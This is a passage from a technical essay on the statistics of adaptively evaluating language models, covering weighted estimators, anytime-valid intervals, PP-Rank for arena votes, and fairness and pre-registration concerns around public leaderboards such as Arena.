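If the policy chooses models at random with known probabilities, the evaluator can remove the bias by weighting. Let e_t(x) be the probability that the policy tests model x at step t, given everything seen so far. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate of x's mean over T steps is

(1/T) × the sum of y_t / e_t(x) over the steps at which the policy tested x

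where y_t is the score. An answer that the policy had a one-in-ten chance of collecting counts ten times, to make up for the nine in ten that it would have missed.

The knowledge gradient always tests the model with the largest value, so every other model has a probability of zero and weighting can't work. The evaluator has to add randomness, such as the earlier safeguard of a 1% chance for every model. With eight models, that means choosing uniformly at random on 8% of the steps. The next item must also be a fresh draw. If the models share one queue, A's score on an item helps predict B's, so a policy that has seen A's score already has information about B's result when it decides whether to test B.

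Weighting can be imprecise. For a model with a true mean of 0.70 and a 1% chance of being tested at each of 4,000 steps, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for a plain average of its 40 or so answers. An augmented version uses earlier data to predict the score. It counts this prediction, m, at every step and adds (y − m)/e when the policy tests the model, where y is the observed score and e is the probability of testing the model at that step. If m is close to 0.70, the standard deviation falls to 0.07. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. PULSE corrects its predictions in the same way. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives guarantees for both estimators that rely on the random assignment and not on a model of the scores.

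An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulates two alternatives with identical scores. The policy splits the first half of the samples evenly, then gives the apparent leader 90% of the rest. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimates don't follow a bell curve, because an alternative with an unlucky start gets fewer samples, and so a less precise estimate, than one with a lucky start.

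Their remedy is to give each step a further weight, chosen from past data so that the total variance becomes predictable. Weights proportional to √e_t, for instance, make every step contribute about the same variance. The bell-curve interval is then valid in large samples, although the estimate has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. No weighting helps if the policy permanently stops testing a model.

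### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Other intervals need no probabilities. Add up a model's scores and subtract the true mean once for each answer. The result is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. Some bounds on martingales hold for every number of answers n at once, so it doesn't matter how the policy arrived at n. For independent scores between 0 and 1, one such interval is the average plus or minus

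√[(n + ρ) · ln((n + ρ)/(ρα²))] / (2n)

where α is the permitted error and ρ is a positive constant fixed in advance. With α = 0.05, ρ = 50 and 500 answers, this is ±6.8 points, compared with ±4.0 for an ordinary interval at a mean of 0.70. To cover eight models together, the evaluator can use α/8, which gives ±8.3 points. These intervals are wide, but they are valid under the knowledge gradient as it stands.

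Khosravi and Huo use martingales to rank models that answer the same items. For each ordered pair of models (A, B), they imagine a gambler who starts with one unit and, on each item, bets a fraction λ of their current wealth that A will outscore B. If only A is right, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only B is right, it is multiplied by 1 − λ, and otherwise it stays the same. When A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 at any point is therefore good evidence that A is better.

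Suppose A and B disagree on 20% of items. If A is 12 points better, the wealth of a gambler with λ = 0.5 typically reaches 20 after about 80 shared items. It takes about 3,100 items for a gambler with λ = 0.12 if A is only two points better. The evaluator doesn't know the gap in advance, so the method averages the wealth of five gamblers with different values of λ.

To rank several models, the method starts with every possible ordering, including ties. It rules out an ordering once the bets that should not win under that ordering reach an average wealth of 20, and it reports only what is true in all the remaining orderings. In the simulation with six equal models, it reported something false in 1.6% of runs.

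The evaluator may drop models by any rule based on the observed scores. Using stored results from 395 models, Khosravi and Huo determined which models were in the top three on MMLU with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Ordering models with similar scores took much longer. Halfway through MMLU, their method had confirmed only half of the true pairwise orderings among the twenty best models, and halfway through the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, it had confirmed almost none.

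The method requires every model still in the comparison to answer each item, and a dropped model can't return. It therefore suits Synchronized Successive Rejects better than the knowledge gradient, which often stops evaluating a model and resumes later.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying that one model beats another by more than a chosen margin when the models' answers vary between runs. On GSM8K, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two complete runs. It requires complete runs of every model, so it can't save money through allocation, but an evaluator could use it on a few finalists.

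### PP-Rank: human votes and an automatic judge

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces PP-Rank, a method that combines weighting with an automatic judge. PP-Rank is for public arenas, where a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The policy picks each pair with a known probability π. The judge, a language model, predicts the votes for these prompts and for a large pool of prompts that no person has rated.

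For a single pair of models, the estimated win rate is roughly

λ × (average prediction on the unrated prompts) + the average over all rounds of (human vote − λ × prediction)/π

where rounds with other pairs count as zero. Suppose λ = 1 and the judge predicts that A beats B on 60% of prompts. If people chose A five points less often than the judge predicted, the estimate is 55%. PP-Rank applies the same correction to Bradley-Terry scores, which assign each model a strength and predict each vote from the difference between two strengths. It sets λ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In large samples, adding the judge never increases the total variance of the estimated strengths.

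As the number of votes grows, the chance that all the reported rank ranges and top-k statements are right at once is at least the stated confidence level. This requires that prompts are drawn independently, every pair has a minimum probability of being sampled, and the sampling probabilities converge. The evaluator must also choose the final date in advance, because the guarantee doesn't cover repeated checking.

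Human votes are still necessary. Sargent and colleagues proved that if the probability of selecting a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly.

The main experiment used stored answers from ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 unrated prompts per run. The table shows how often each approach certified the best model and ruled out the other nine.

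| Sampling | Data used | Best model certified |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Votes only | 38% |
| Adaptive | Votes only | 52% |
| Adaptive | Votes and judge (PP-Rank) | 74% |

Under a policy that mostly compared the top five models, the judge's predictions cut the mean squared error by 36%. Under the same policy, 90% intervals from unweighted votes contained the true difference only 40% of the time for the worst-covered pair. With weighting, coverage was 88%, both for votes alone and for PP-Rank.

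In a separate simulation with four models at real prices, PP-Rank reduced the cost by 53% with a perfect judge, by 14% with a mediocre one and by almost nothing with a useless one. The votes in the main experiment came from a reward model (a program that scores answers), not people. Real voters may agree less with the judge, so the gains in precision are less certain than the benefit of weighting.

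### One-step rules for other goals

An evaluator who wants something other than the single best model can keep the one-step method and change the final reward. Yang and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the policy finds exactly the right set of models and 0 otherwise. To find every model within a margin ε of the best, they replace each rival's gap d_x in the improved knowledge gradient with d_x − ε, the rival's distance from the cut-off.

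Changing the goal of an evaluation can reverse which rival gets more answers. Suppose the leader's true mean is 0.72 and two rivals are at 0.70 and 0.66, with equal variances. If the goal is to find the best model, optimal computing budget allocation gives the rival at 0.70 nine times as many answers as the one at 0.66. If the goal is to find all models within 0.05 of the best, the cut-off is 0.67, and the same approximation gives the rival at 0.66 nine times as many answers as the one at 0.70.

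For a fixed threshold, the leader no longer matters. If each model has one score to compare with the threshold, its best long-run share is proportional to

variance / (distance from the threshold)²

Suppose a safety team wants to know which of three models succeed at more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the true success rates are 18%, 10% and 50%. The model at 18% should get 97% of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the model at 50% would get only seven, which is too few to support a published claim about it. This is a good reason to set a minimum number of answers for each model.

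Both rules have the best possible posterior convergence rate, like the improved rule for a single winner. Yang and colleagues tested each rule on seven problems at two budgets, and each made the fewest mistakes in all 14 comparisons. In one threshold problem with ten alternatives and 11,000 samples, the new rule was wrong in 2% of runs and equal allocation in 26%. The tests assumed independent normal samples with known variances.

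The reward weights all mistakes equally, but calling a dangerous model safe may be much worse than a false alarm. An evaluator can multiply the reward's term for that mistake by, say, ten. This changes the early choices but not the long-run shares.

For a full ranking, the reward can be the weighted share of model pairs placed in the right order, similar to the confusion minimization policy from the translation replay. With equal weights, the order at the bottom of the ranking would count as much as the order at the top.

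### Is unequal testing fair?

Developers use public rankings to advertise their models, so they have reason to object if a competitor gets more tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On some days, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for a model from the non-profit Allen AI. The site had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models named only 47.

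More tests also give a developer more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes, which they could use to train models for the arena. Some developers could test many private variants and publish only the best, as Meta did when it tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will usually be partly luck, which is the winner's problem again.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that any developer may test variants. It estimated that 50 private tests give an advantage of about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 51.6%. Each side has an interest in the dispute, and several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete in the arena.

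The critics ask Arena to return to a rule that its organisers had published, which favours pairs with few votes or uncertain results, so they don't object to adaptive sampling as such. The PP-Rank experiments support part of both positions. Without weighting, worst-case coverage was 88% under the published rule and 72% under a rule that favours the top 30% of models, much like Arena's later policy. Weighting raised coverage under the second rule to 88%.

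In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises to collect at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it, publish a list of retired models, and reweight scores so that they stay unbiased under any sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for unequal sampling as long as no probability is zero. But it doesn't make scores for rarely tested models as precise as the others, or change who receives the data.

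Testing every model equally is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it can be very wasteful. In a simulation by Khosravi and Huo, identifying the top three models took 22% of the full evaluation if each model stopped once its own status was clear, and 84% if all the models had to stop together. When agents cost several dollars per task, that difference can determine whether the evaluation happens. A company choosing a model privately has little obligation to the losing developers, so it can reasonably test models unequally to save money. The publisher of a public ranking has a stronger reason to guarantee each model a minimum number of tests and to show how uncertain each score is.

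### What to publish in advance

An evaluator who can change the rules after seeing some scores can favour a model, even without meaning to. The table lists what she should decide before the first answer, with examples for eight models and 4,000 answers.

| Choice | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight named versions, with no private variants | Publishing only the luckiest variant |
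| Allocation policy | Knowledge gradient, with 8% of later steps uniformly random | Extra tests for a favoured model |
| Prior and noise | The same prior for all models, and σ = 0.45 | A head start for a well-known developer |
| Minimum samples | 50 answers from each model before the rule starts | Dropping a model after a few unlucky answers |
| Items | Random order from a recorded seed | Easy items for some models and hard ones for others |
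| Stopping point | 4,000 answers, whatever the scores | Stopping when a favoured model leads |
| Final estimator | Augmented weighting for all scores, and new items for the winner | Choosing the most flattering average |

She should also record the selection probabilities at every step, which are needed to calculate the weights. If developers could exploit the item order, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the evaluation and the seed itself afterwards. Arena publishes its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, and states that it can't pause or stop testing a public model once testing has begun.

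If the evaluator may extend the budget when two models are close, she should say so and use intervals that are valid at every sample size. The intervals' settings also need to be fixed in advance, though Gao and colleagues allow evaluators to choose them using earlier data that are independent of the scores in the final analysis. They add that readers can't tell from a finished score table whether repeated runs were independent. Two runs with different random seeds may still share a cache, so the evaluator should explain in the published plan how she will keep them separate.
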